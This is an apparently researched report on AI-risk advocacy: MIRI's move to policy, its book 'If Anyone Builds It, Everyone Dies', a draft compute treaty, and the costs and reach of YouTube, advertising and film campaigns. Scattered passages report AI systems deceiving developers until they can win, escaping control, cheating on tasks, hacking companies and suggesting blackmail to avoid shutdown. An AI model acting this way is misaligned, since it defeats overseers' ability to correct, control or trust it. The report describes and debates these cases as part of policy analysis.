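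Meanwhile, people outside the field had listened. Yudkowsky's TIME article was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the AI companies had all publicly warned of extinction. In December, Bourgon took part in a US Senate forum on AI, which Senator Chuck Schumer opened by asking participants for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Bourgon's *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023) still described MIRI as a research non-profit that studies how to make AI systems safe.

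This was weak evidence for a change of strategy. A widely read article and a curious senator show that people will listen to the argument, but not that a government would stop its own AI companies. Bourgon himself thought policy work "very unlikely to save us" and chose it because every other plan he knew of looked worse.

MIRI now put policy first, communications second, as a way to get its policies adopted, and research third. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from reckless or malicious users. If governments would not agree to that yet, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

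MIRI meant the halt to be temporary, and would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to find ways to make humans more intelligent first, then leave alignment to those smarter people. This hope is much stranger than anything in PauseAI's or ControlAI's plans, and it helps explain why MIRI is content with a pause of decades.

### What happened to the researchers

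MIRI's alignment research shrank but did not stop. MIRI was still supporting some of it at the end of 2024 (MIRI, 2024), and a year later an appeal to donors described it as a small amount of in-house work (MIRI, 2025). By then MIRI had built a technical governance team, whose researchers study questions such as whether anyone could monitor the chips used for frontier AI. The communications team grew from two people at the start of 2024, according to MIRI's recap of that year, to about seven by December 2025. MIRI spent roughly $7.1 million in 2025, and its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a later gift of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz.

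At least one staff member recorded their disagreement with the new direction in the strategy update itself. This person accepted a short push on policy but thought MIRI was better at research than at public argument. The dissenter argued that technical evidence aimed at government scientists, regulators and the people who run AI laboratories would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public, and that substantial regulation was unlikely within one to three years. Nearly three years later, no government has agreed to the halt MIRI wants, so the forecast about regulation has held up fairly well. It is less clear whether more research would have worked better. Company leaders have become more open to a slowdown since then, but alarming incidents over one summer seem to have influenced them more than any paper.

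Readers of the update mostly welcomed it, but one thought MIRI would probably fail in politics and only discourage people from doing technical research. Another wondered whether people MIRI had hired to do mathematics could learn to do outreach.

### A deliberately blunt message

In May 2024 MIRI's communications manager set out how it would speak to the public. The objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI feared that the usual legislative compromises would make a bill to keep humanity alive useless. It concluded that lawmakers would pass a strong enough law only if they really understood that building superintelligence would kill everyone, "including their children".

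MIRI's main audience was therefore policymakers and their staff. It also wanted to reach their advisers, particularly those with a national security background, who are used to thinking about unlikely disasters. It did not expect to convince most recognised AI experts and didn't think it had to. The public mattered because elected politicians want to please voters. MIRI also meant to keep talking to technical people, partly because they were best able to find mistakes in its arguments.

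Several people had advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic, but she declined. She wrote that plenty of organisations already took the diplomatic approach, that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI, and that audiences could tell when somebody was managing them. Her main reason was that a softened message would never persuade anyone to do something as drastic as MIRI was asking. She accepted that MIRI might lose some invitations in the short run.

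In a printed briefing from that September, MIRI (2024) compares humanity's prospects under a superintelligence that doesn't value people to those of crabgrass on the site of a planned car park. It warns that humanity probably wouldn't survive waiting to see what happens.

ControlAI also believes in speaking plainly, but it asks less of lawmakers than MIRI does. They can sign its British statement just because eminent scientists are worried. MIRI wants them to follow the argument and accept its conclusion. Fewer politicians will do that, but those who did would be much firmer allies.

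The strategy divided MIRI's output into "rock" content, such as books and websites that stay useful for years, and "wave" content, which follows the news. Someone might see an interview, look up the book, then subscribe to a newsletter that keeps them thinking about the subject. MIRI decided to start with rock content: a new website, a short book for general readers, and an online reference for details the book would have to leave out.

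MIRI also decided not to organise protests, which it thought others did better. It would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous either, because his time was already a bottleneck and it wanted other people to speak for it.

### The argument of the book

Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. The book has fewer than 300 pages, and its chapters open with parables. The middle section is a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its makers. In *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a MIRI employee admitted that some people find Yudkowsky's other writing arrogant, but promised that this book was not condescending. The online supplement contains longer answers to objections.

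Yudkowsky and Soares build on the case Yudkowsky made in TIME and explain more fully why training would give an AI system the wrong goals. Training rewards behaviour, and a system can behave well for reasons its makers never intended. Evolution shaped people to seek out sugar because it contained energy, and people later invented sweeteners that contain none. A superintelligence, they argue, would likewise want things that only loosely resemble what its developers rewarded, and hardly any of those things would need living humans. It would be clever enough to hide this until it could win, so developers would have to get alignment right before they could test it in conditions where failure mattered. Nobody knows how to do that, and they conclude that any superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They propose an international ban.

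### Endorsements, pre-orders and publicity

MIRI collected endorsements for its book before publication. A newsletter it sent out before the launch, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel-winning economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church. It also lists Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's AI centre, and Jon Wolfsthal, who advised the Obama administration on nuclear security. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI had hoped to reach people like Shanahan and Wolfsthal. Other endorsers included the television presenter Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist.

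Some endorsements of the book stop short of endorsing its conclusion. On the book's site, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the former homeland security official Suzanne Spaulding says that the authors raise a very serious issue that demands attention, which she could say while still opposing a ban. Max Tegmark, who calls it the most important book of the decade, was already a campaigner. Such endorsements may still have mattered more than usual. One reader, commenting on *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought good ones were especially helpful to a book with such an extreme title.

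Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares asked their supporters to pre-order *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bestseller lists generally count pre-orders as first-week sales, so a few thousand committed buyers can bring a book to wider attention. MIRI held a competition to design advertisements for the book. Scott Alexander gave his blog's readers the team's announcements and an invitation to an online launch party in his remarks on the book. Several supporters commenting on Soares's announcement, *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, complained that the cover looked bad, and one wanted it tested against alternatives.

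| Measure | Result | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times lists dated 5 October 2025 | 7th in combined print and e-book non-fiction, 8th in hardcover non-fiction | A strong first week, including pre-orders |
| Total sales | No confirmed figure | |
| Income | Far below the cost of producing and promoting the book | MIRI treated the book as a campaign expense |
| Translations | Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian by March 2026, with Dutch, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese to follow by the end of April | Foreign publishers expected people to buy it |
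| Interviews | "Millions" of views, by MIRI's count | Reach, with no sign of how long people watched |
| Lists of the year's best books | The New Yorker, the Guardian, Audible and Booklist | Approval from some editors and critics |

MIRI (2025) reported the rankings on social media, and the encyclopedia article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives their date. A summary of *MIRI Newsletter 125* lists the translations, and the publisher's page for Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) gives most of the critics' lists.

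No public data show how many buyers were existing supporters and how many were new readers, but supporters probably contributed a lot to the first week's ranking. Half a year later, MIRI (2026) told its subscribers that the book might never have reached the list without their help. This was partly flattery, since MIRI was asking them to do the same for a film, but it is consistent with a ranking from the first days on sale, when few strangers could have heard about the book from a friend. The translations are better evidence of wider interest, because a publisher in Tokyo or Sofia has no reason to print a book for the AI safety community.

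Supporters' orders helped to put "bestseller" on the book's cover, which made it easier to interest broadcasters. The authors appeared on Ezra Klein's and Sam Harris's podcasts, on CNN and ABC, on Steve Bannon's *War Room*, and with Hank Green, a science presenter with a large young audience. Many of their interviewers had no previous connection with AI safety. They included people on the left and the right, which was useful because the campaign needs votes from both.

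A few days before the book's publication, The New York Times ran a profile of Yudkowsky that called him a doomsday preacher. MIRI wanted a wider range of spokespeople, but coverage still focused on him. By mid-2026, however, Soares and Bourgon were doing most of the interviews listed in MIRI's updates.

### Parables and certainty

MIRI found that journalists were polarised over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with some calling it a must-read and others dismissing it. Much of the disagreement was about the book's method, including its use of parables. Penguin, the British publisher, quotes Stephen Fry on its page for the book, where he praises the parables and says they explain AI to the general reader better than any other book he has read on the subject. Critics saw them as a substitute for evidence.

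Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made this charge most directly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, where they complained that no observation could prove the book's argument wrong. They are hardly neutral, because they run Mechanize, a start-up that wants AI to automate people's jobs, but the complaint deserves an answer. A parable about evolution can show that training might produce unintended desires, but not how often this will happen in a machine that engineers train quite differently, inspect as they go, and retrain when it misbehaves.

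In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this criticism by distinguishing easy predictions from hard ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. Similarly, they claim to know how a contest with a superintelligence would end without knowing the steps. People can be confident about the ice because they have seen ice melt many times. Nobody has yet observed a superintelligence, so the critics dispute whether this prediction is an easy one.

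Some parts of the argument can be tested on existing systems. In a post for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled that AI agents had broken out of OpenAI's systems that summer, coordinated to cheat on their tasks and hacked other companies. These incidents support one step of the argument, that training can produce behaviour the developers never wanted. They are weaker evidence for the later steps, because investigators discovered what the agents had done and people could still stop them.

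Much therefore depends on how suddenly AI becomes too powerful to stop. If it happens gradually, developers can learn from weaker systems that misbehave in survivable ways, and the summer's incidents might even be good news. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the last step, to an AI too powerful to stop, is always different. They compare alignment to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but can't repair after launch. A system too weak to take over has little to gain from trying, so its good behaviour reveals little about what it would do if it could succeed. This is one of their better arguments, though it shows only that tests could mislead developers.

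The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) objected to the authors' confidence, pointing out that many predicted catastrophes never happened and that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer added that someone can be overconfident and inconsistent and still be right. In an Asterisk magazine review quoted by a commenter under MIRI's fundraising post, Clara Collier found the book more accessible but less coherent than the authors' earlier writing. Kraus's title is milder because it leaves open whether the authors are right.

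Yudkowsky had expected to put some people off. "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening", he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. MIRI also insists that the book's title is a conditional prediction about what will happen if someone builds superintelligence with present methods. The book ends by arguing that people can still choose not to build it.

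That answers the charge of fatalism, but MIRI still claims certainty, which the case for a ban does not need. It takes the stronger position because its leaders believe it, and its strategy rules out saying anything weaker for effect. As a result, a reviewer who finds one doubtful step can reject the claim in the book's title, and readers may not notice that the remaining argument is still alarming.

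### The draft treaty

Many readers also found the book's remedy weak. MIRI had published a draft treaty on the book's website for the launch, and its governance team developed the draft into the fuller agreement by Scher and colleagues that November.

The fuller draft would forbid training runs above 10^24 computing operations, the same cap that ControlAI proposed in 2023 and a tenth of PauseAI's. It would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 only under monitoring. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100s (a standard AI chip), or the equivalent, would have to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors could check. Sixteen H100s can do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take about two years at full speed to reach the cap. Anyone trying to cheat would need many more chips, and it is difficult to hide the purchase and power supply of thousands of them.

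The draft also restricts research, because better methods would eventually let someone build a dangerous system with less computing power than the cap allows. This restriction is the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but a new training method might exist only in a few people's heads. If some research continued despite the ban, the members would have to keep lowering the cap until it interfered with ordinary uses of AI.

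A common objection to the proposed treaty is that the United States and China would both sign it and then build secret data centres. In response, the site of MIRI's latest campaign, *Do not accept*, cites the concentration of advanced chipmaking in two companies, ASML and TSMC, and the nuclear agreements that Washington and Moscow reached despite distrusting each other. The nuclear comparison is more encouraging about inspection than about motive, because those agreements let both sides keep the weapons they had, whereas this treaty would stop both countries from getting something they think might decide the contest between them.

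The other doubt is whether China would be willing to halt frontier AI development. MIRI keeps a memo, updated in October 2026, of statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures in China, and argues that the country has been open to global governance of AI since at least 2017. The memo is useful evidence against the assumption that China would never negotiate. But "global governance" can mean almost anything, and a government can support it without being ready to halt its own frontier development.

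*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report by MIRI's governance team, compares several possible futures, including one in which governments regulate as lightly as they do now and another in which countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. The team judged every path to carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe except the one in which countries build an off switch for AI development and then halt it. That conclusion follows from MIRI's view of alignment, and a reader who thinks alignment is merely difficult could rank the futures differently.

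### Briefings and testimony

Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers have done most of MIRI's work with officials. By December 2025, MIRI was spending more and more time with policymakers in Washington (MIRI, 2025). As a charity it can do only limited lobbying, so in its strategy update it had left much of the advocacy to organisations with a different legal status. The governance team also answers governments' requests for comments, and in 2024 and 2025 it joined the working groups on the EU AI Act's code of practice.

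In late November 2025 Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, at one of the hearings that followed ControlAI's briefings in Ottawa. The hearing shows how the two organisations can help each other, since ControlAI is good at getting lawmakers to a meeting and MIRI can send someone who has studied the problem for years. Scher had a similar role that year when he spoke about verification to the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers.

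### How MIRI judged the results

In its appeal to donors less than three months after publication, MIRI said it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. It saw promising signs: news reports about AI companies now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, conversations with policymakers were more productive than a year before, and some members of Congress had said the book affected their thinking.

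Most of this evidence is staff impressions, based partly on how friends and strangers responded in conversation. People who know that someone works for MIRI may be polite about its book. AI was also becoming more capable, which would have made the subject more familiar anyway. MIRI evidently saw the problem, because one of the people it wanted to hire for 2026 would measure which arguments worked, though that person would have been even more useful before the launch.

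A MIRI employee answering questions under the fundraising post argued more modestly that the book was unlike anything MIRI had tried before, so donors could take it as some evidence that the institute can succeed at unfamiliar work. This seems fair, since a research group with a tiny communications staff had published a bestseller on schedule and got its authors onto national television, which few non-profits manage. But that is a different achievement from moving a government towards a treaty, which was the book's purpose.

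### From a single book to many experiments

MIRI's communications team had organised all of 2025 around the launch. For 2026 it wanted to try many things at once and reach as many people as possible with its ideas. In its appeal to donors, MIRI had predicted that it would produce less new material and give more help to people with their own audiences. It still produced a good deal of material itself. In June 2026 it announced AI StopWatch, a news channel by its own writers and analysts (MIRI, *Announcing*, 2026). The channel covers the daily news, which the 2024 plan had left for later while MIRI started with slow "rock" content.

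MIRI has also published a series of short memos for officials. In the newest, from around the start of December 2026, MIRI disputes that a company or government could simply shut down a rogue AI agent, because agents may soon be able to keep themselves running without people. If so, the off switch MIRI asked for in 2024 will be useful only for a limited time, and it may no longer work if governments build it and then wait.

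MIRI's largest new public effort is *Do not accept*, a campaign made with Don't Panic that began by early November 2026. Its website imitates the terms and conditions that people accept online without reading. It lists what AI companies have supposedly signed everyone up for, including AI systems that already escape control, broken safety promises and a high chance of death. Visitors can watch a film and add their names to a refusal. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) reported plans to show the film in cinemas and advertise outdoors in New York.

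This user of the LessWrong forum liked the idea of an emotional appeal but doubted that the film would convince anyone new. The film never explains what superintelligence is or why it would kill people, so it mostly persuades viewers that extinction would be bad, which they already believed. Others replied that viewers know the idea from films like *The Terminator*. They also argued that any advertising was better than none, because an issue nobody advertises looks like one few people care about.

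The criticism is stronger if the film is judged by MIRI's own strategy, which was based on the view that only people who truly understand the danger will insist on strong enough laws. But under that strategy, MIRI always expected people to first encounter it through something short and read the argument afterwards. The film can serve as that introduction only if enough viewers go on to read the explanation on the website.

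MIRI has also moved towards the kind of campaigning it once left to others. It now asks people to contact their representatives about an international pause and to pledge to march in Washington. The march will go ahead only if 100,000 people pledge. This condition protects MIRI from the embarrassment of a small crowd and assures each person that the journey will be worthwhile. But 100,000 is about a hundred times the size of PauseAI UK's march in November, so the Washington march may never happen.

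## Videos, advertising and film

MIRI's new film is one of many attempts to reach people who will never read a book about AI or join a march. Campaigns have paid popular YouTubers, trained new ones and bought advertising, and in March 2026 a documentary about AI opened in American cinemas. Platforms count views and often watch time, so these methods are easier to compare with one another than briefings or protests are. The counts measure reach but not whether viewers changed their minds.

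### Sponsored videos

The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, according to a Washington Post article that also appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). One paid collaboration with a YouTuber got 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

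In his summary of ControlAI's results, Andrea Miotti cites 14 videos with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers in total. Total views of the videos would be a better measure of their reach. The subscriber figure can be too high, because many subscribers miss any given video and a person who follows two of the channels counts twice. It can also be too low, because YouTube recommends videos to people who don't subscribe. Drew Spartz's channel Species, for example, has a little over 300,000 subscribers, but one of its videos has had 10 million views. For ControlAI's 14 videos, the known view counts for two of them add up to 3.4 million, about a sixth of the subscriber figure.

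Some of the creators worked with ControlAI for free, and it is unclear what the others charged. In a comment on Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Spartz estimated that a sponsor could pay $30,000 to $70,000 for a long video that gets a million views. At that rate, ControlAI's two big videos would have cost $100,000 to $240,000 together.

Some videos prompt a much larger share of viewers to act than others. In May 2025 a small channel called Siliconversations published a video about how quickly viewers could email their representatives with ControlAI's tool. It reportedly led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5 per cent. ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations, a channel that makes animated films, had about 18 times as many views but reportedly led to far fewer emails, probably because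 Siliconversations spent its whole video on the request. At Spartz's prices, a sponsor would pay $2,400 to $5,600 for 80,000 views, or about $1 to $3 per email.

### Channels about AI risk

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, started the channel AI in Context in 2025. Its first long video retells "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI development speeds up until people lose control of it. The makers expected 15,000 to 50,000 views and had 8.9 million by December. The same team, working in much the same way, made a second video about the time Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". It cost slightly more and got 2.7 million views, which is still a large audience but less than a third of the first video's. One video's view count is therefore a poor guide to how many views the next will get.

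The table compares these videos with two other channels, a sponsored episode and the documentary. Michael Dickens, who also commented on Abramovitch and Chen's post, calculated the views per dollar.

| Video or channel | Cost | Views | Watch time | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Context, "AI 2027" | About $160,000, including staff time | 8.9 million | 1.4 million hours | Broader than 80,000 Hours' readers, with little data on who they are |
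| AI in Context, "MechaHitler" | About $174,000, including staff time | 2.7 million | 419,000 hours | The same |
| Rational Animations, all videos to September 2025 | About $4.4 million | About 5 per dollar | Estimated at a third of each video | People who like animated explainers and stories |
| Species, all videos to September 2025 | About $200,000 | About 35 per dollar | 30 to 35 per cent of each video | General YouTube viewers |
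| SciShow episode sponsored by ControlAI | Undisclosed | 1.8 million | No confirmed figure | Followers of popular science |
| *The AI Doc* | No confirmed figure | $1.3 million in cinema tickets | 104 minutes for a full viewing | Cinema-goers |

A video's title can affect its audience more than its budget does. Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown, and at first it flopped. He then found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper that let him replace "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video became his 10-million-view hit. The detail was real, but the title alone would have given a more lurid impression of the experiment than the paper does.

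### What a dollar buys

Abramovitch and Chen wanted donors to be able to compare AI safety projects the way they compare charities that treat malaria. They began with YouTube because its numbers are easy to get. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

They divide the result by the videos' cost, counting unpaid work at the rate the creator could charge and subtracting any income from advertisers and sponsors. The three weights are matters of judgement.

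- Qa is the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the world's population counts as 1, and someone with more influence, money or relevant talent counts for more. Most channels should get between 1 and 10.
- Qf is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has been explaining AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If one minute of Miles is worth two minutes of another video, the other video gets 0.5.
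- Qm is how closely the message matches what the donor most wants viewers to hear. It runs from 1 down to −1 for the opposite message.

The last weight makes a large difference to a campaign. In Abramovitch and Chen's example, a donor who mainly wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety might give a weight of 0.5 to a video calling for a pause. PauseAI would presumably give the same video a weight of 1, which would double its score.

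For example, Abramovitch and Chen estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of the videos on Miles's own channel, assuming that they saw a third of each one. They put the cost at $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years, which gives 31.6 minutes per dollar. They gave his audience a weight of 12, partly because three people had told them they worked in AI safety because of him. If the other two weights are 1, his score is about 380.

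Miles replied with different figures. His channel's watch time was 46.4 million minutes, and his videos for another channel, Computerphile, brought the total to about 144 million. He thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants. With those numbers his score is about 5,700, fifteen times the first estimate. That is probably too high, because it leaves out his unpaid time and whatever Computerphile spent. If only his own channel counts and the cost stays at $1 million, he scores about 560. If his audience were given a weight of 4, as Rational Animations' audience was, any of these scores would fall by two-thirds.

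In the original ranking, the best value came from two channels that earn money from their audiences, Species and the interview podcast Cognitive Revolution, and from polished videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Rational Animations came eighth, mainly because it had spent more than all the other channels combined. AI in Context scored well despite spending over $100,000 on one video, although Chen had expected cheap videos to do best.

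Several readers objected to counting minutes at all. Dickens argued that a viewer's first minute on a subject is worth far more than the hundredth. He ranked the channels twice more without the quality weights, first by views per dollar and then by the geometric mean of views and minutes.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Rank by views | Rank by views and minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 1 | 5 |
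| AI in Context | 36 | 2 | 1 |
| Species | 35 | 3 | 2 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 4 | 3 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 5 | 4 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 10 | 10 |

AI in Context and Species do well in both rankings, so their position is fairly secure. Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in September 2025, comes first or fifth depending on what is counted. The institute's podcast may not belong near the top. Trazzi pointed out that the 17 million views credited to it were for the institute's whole YouTube channel, including popular films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, and that the podcast had about 1 million. That would reduce its result from 35 views per dollar to about 2.

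Trazzi also disputed his own score of 18 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. He said Abramovitch and Chen had underestimated his watch time about tenfold and overestimated his costs, and he calculated a score of 389 instead. Abramovitch defended the cost estimate because Trazzi had worked for 13 weeks but charged for only four. If Trazzi is right about the watch time and Abramovitch about the costs, the score is about 120. Trazzi also wanted a quality weight of 1 for his clips instead of 0.1, which alone would multiply the score by ten.

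Sponsorship prices give some support to counting minutes watched. Spartz reported that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for a view of a long video, and thought short clips rarely get people to do anything. Much of that gap may reflect length, since someone may watch a clip for half a minute and a long video for ten minutes. Another reader, Matt Brooks, made the best case for short clips. He argued that people who sit through half an hour on AI risk are often already convinced, whereas a clip may be the first thing a stranger hears about it and may lead the platform to show that person more.

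Mox, a San Francisco community space, used the estimate of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar to help justify a three-month paid fellowship it advertised for twenty new creators. But Abramovitch and Chen measured channels that already had an audience, and warned that the average return may differ from the return on additional spending. Twenty beginners will probably do worse than the established channels did, unless one of them has a hit.

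### Paid advertising

Advertising buys much less attention per dollar than a successful video. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that promoting a video on YouTube costs about three cents per 15-second view, or about 8 viewer minutes per dollar. A 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl, at $8 million for 120 million viewers, would have bought about the same. Paying people the world's average income to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar. The "AI 2027" video got about 525 minutes per dollar and the "MechaHitler" video about 145, not weighted for quality.

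Advertising has the advantage that a campaign can buy more of it whenever it has the money, whereas nobody can produce another "AI 2027" on demand. Chen also thought advertisements might be good at reaching new people. The researcher Neel Nanda doubted that these people would be as good an audience, since they had not chosen to watch and might have little interest.

ControlAI's plan for $50 million a year sets aside $16 million, about a third of the budget, for advertising space. Miotti and colleagues expect this to buy about 2 billion impressions in the United States, ten times their present reach from paid and unpaid material together. An impression is one showing of an advertisement to one person, who may ignore it. They take $9 per thousand impressions as a typical YouTube price, which would buy about 1.8 billion, but the price can range from $3 to $23.

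The estimate of 2 billion impressions holds only if the whole $16 million is spent in the United States. If the money also covers the 40 per cent of advertising planned for other countries, the remaining $9.6 million buys about 1.1 billion American impressions. The table uses an American adult population of about 267 million.

| Assumption | American impressions | Per adult, spread evenly | Per person, if aimed at a tenth of adults |
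|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's main estimate | 2 billion | 7.5 | 75 |
| $16 million covers all countries | 1.1 billion | 4 | 40 |
| ControlAI's cautious estimate | 800 million | 3 | 30 |

By its own standard, ControlAI could not reach the whole country with this budget. Miotti and colleagues expect that the average person must see each key message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it. Even on the main estimate, the average American adult would see only 7.5 advertisements across all the messages, barely enough to remember one. They acknowledge that aiming at a tenth of adults would be more realistic. On the cautious estimate, those 27 million people would see enough advertisements to remember three or four messages.

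The 7-to-10 rule comes from marketing. Miotti and colleagues cite research on repeated advertising to support it, though they admit that most such research is about selling products. An unfamiliar argument about human extinction may take more repetition than a brand name, particularly if people see only a few seconds of it. At Abramovitch and Chen's price of three cents for 15 seconds, $16 million would buy about half a minute of attention per adult for the year.

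With total funding of $500 million to $1 billion, ControlAI expects its larger plan to reach every American at least a dozen times, even if 30 times the advertising money buys only four times as many impressions. Thirty times $16 million is $480 million, so the lower end of the funding range would leave almost nothing for staff. Each thousand impressions would then cost about $150. Miotti and colleagues think it much more likely that the extra money would buy 10 to 15 times as many impressions.

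The Future of Life Institute advertises on a large scale through a campaign called Protect What's Human. Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*, described it as an $8 million advertising blitz with 60-second ads. However, in the institute's own announcement, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, Hardin (2026) wrote that the campaign "could spend up to $8 million" and would start in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

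About 30 million people live in those five states. If the institute spent the full $8 million there, it would spend about 27 cents per person, compared with about 5 cents if ControlAI spread $16 million across the country. The institute could therefore afford to show people its advertisements repeatedly. No confirmed figure exists for how many people saw the advertisements or for how long. At 8 viewer minutes per dollar, $8 million would buy 64 million minutes, fewer than the 84 million that people spent watching "AI 2027". The institute's campaign calls for regulation of AI, so viewers could remember its message without having heard of a ban on superintelligence.

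### *The AI Doc*

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026, and Focus Features released it in American cinemas on 27 March. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, interviews experts about the dangers and promise of AI as he prepares to become a father.

The film gave the campaigners who appear in it publicity that they did not have to write or place. Its trailer, which had 5.8 million views on YouTube by mid-April, prominently features Jeffrey Ladish. He is a former Anthropic security engineer whose non-profit, Palisade Research, studies how AI can evade human control.

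The film's cinema release reached far fewer people than the trailer, and fewer than a good YouTube video. It took $1.3 million, which at about $12 a ticket is roughly 110,000 admissions, or one for every 50 or so views of the trailer. If everyone stayed to the end, they watched for about 190,000 hours in total, less than half the figure for the "MechaHitler" video. Those hours may be worth more, since cinema audiences paid to see the whole argument, while the average YouTube viewer saw only 35 per cent of "MechaHitler". These estimates exclude anyone who watched the film at home.

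### Who pays, and whether viewers know

The Washington Post article of April 2026 described the sponsored videos as part of a wider effort to recruit influencers. Its reporter attended a Berkeley event for the Frame Fellowship, which supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks. Some had previously made videos about romance novels or climate change. During the fellowship, 60 per cent of the creators' work had to be about AI's effects on society, from workplace automation to catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects since the previous year and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them.

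The AI industry's allies say such spending manufactures alarm. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The article also reported that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity. The newspaper disclosed that it has a partnership with OpenAI.

In reply, the campaigners mostly defended the strategy. Miotti said there was a "massive awareness gap" and that creators are a major source of information for the public. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute pointed to the unusual range of politicians and commentators who now support shared demands on AI. Green said he wanted viewers to hear a variety of views, and mentioned unsponsored interviews on his channel with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of MIRI's book. He added that he leaned towards thinking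 it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

Green's answer raises the question of whether a paid presenter believes the message, which a "paid" label does not settle. YouTube's *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements* distinguishes a sponsorship, in which a company pays for some or all of a video, from an endorsement, in which the message also reflects the creator's own opinions or experience. Viewers may not notice the difference. Miotti and colleagues want to reach people through figures they already trust, because most people rely on such figures when an issue is complicated. If a trusted presenter explains a danger he privately doubts, viewers could reasonably assume he believes it is real.

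Fellowships and grants are harder for viewers to spot than a sponsored episode. A creator who receives a grant to cover AI for two months may make dozens of videos, none with its own sponsor. Nobody quoted in the article accused a particular creator of hiding a payment, and some of the funded videos are about current AI systems rather than extinction. The same problem exists elsewhere in American politics. Pew Research Center noted in 2026 that candidates in California were paying influencers, in some cases hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that observers worried about the lack of transparency and legal requirements.

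Even without such a law, the campaigns could publish a list of every creator they fund, with the amount and any conditions on content. This might put off a few creators, but it would address much of the suspicion and let outsiders work out what the sponsored views cost.

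## Open statements and alliances with unions, churches and politicians

People sign open statements under their own names, which makes their views clearer than those of a presenter in a sponsored video can be. The signatures also show readers who else shares their concern. A pastor or union official who worries about superintelligence may keep quiet for fear of being the only one, even if many colleagues privately agree. Once hundreds of respected people have signed the same text, the next person to speak can point to them.

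The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The stated aim was to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when people know it, know that others know it, and know that those others know they know it. The institute launched the statement with hundreds of names already attached, so nobody had to be seen signing first.

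### The Statement on Superintelligence

The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. It doesn't explain who would judge whether scientists agree, or how public support would be measured, such as by a vote or a poll. A short introduction lists reasons for concern, from economic obsolescence to extinction.

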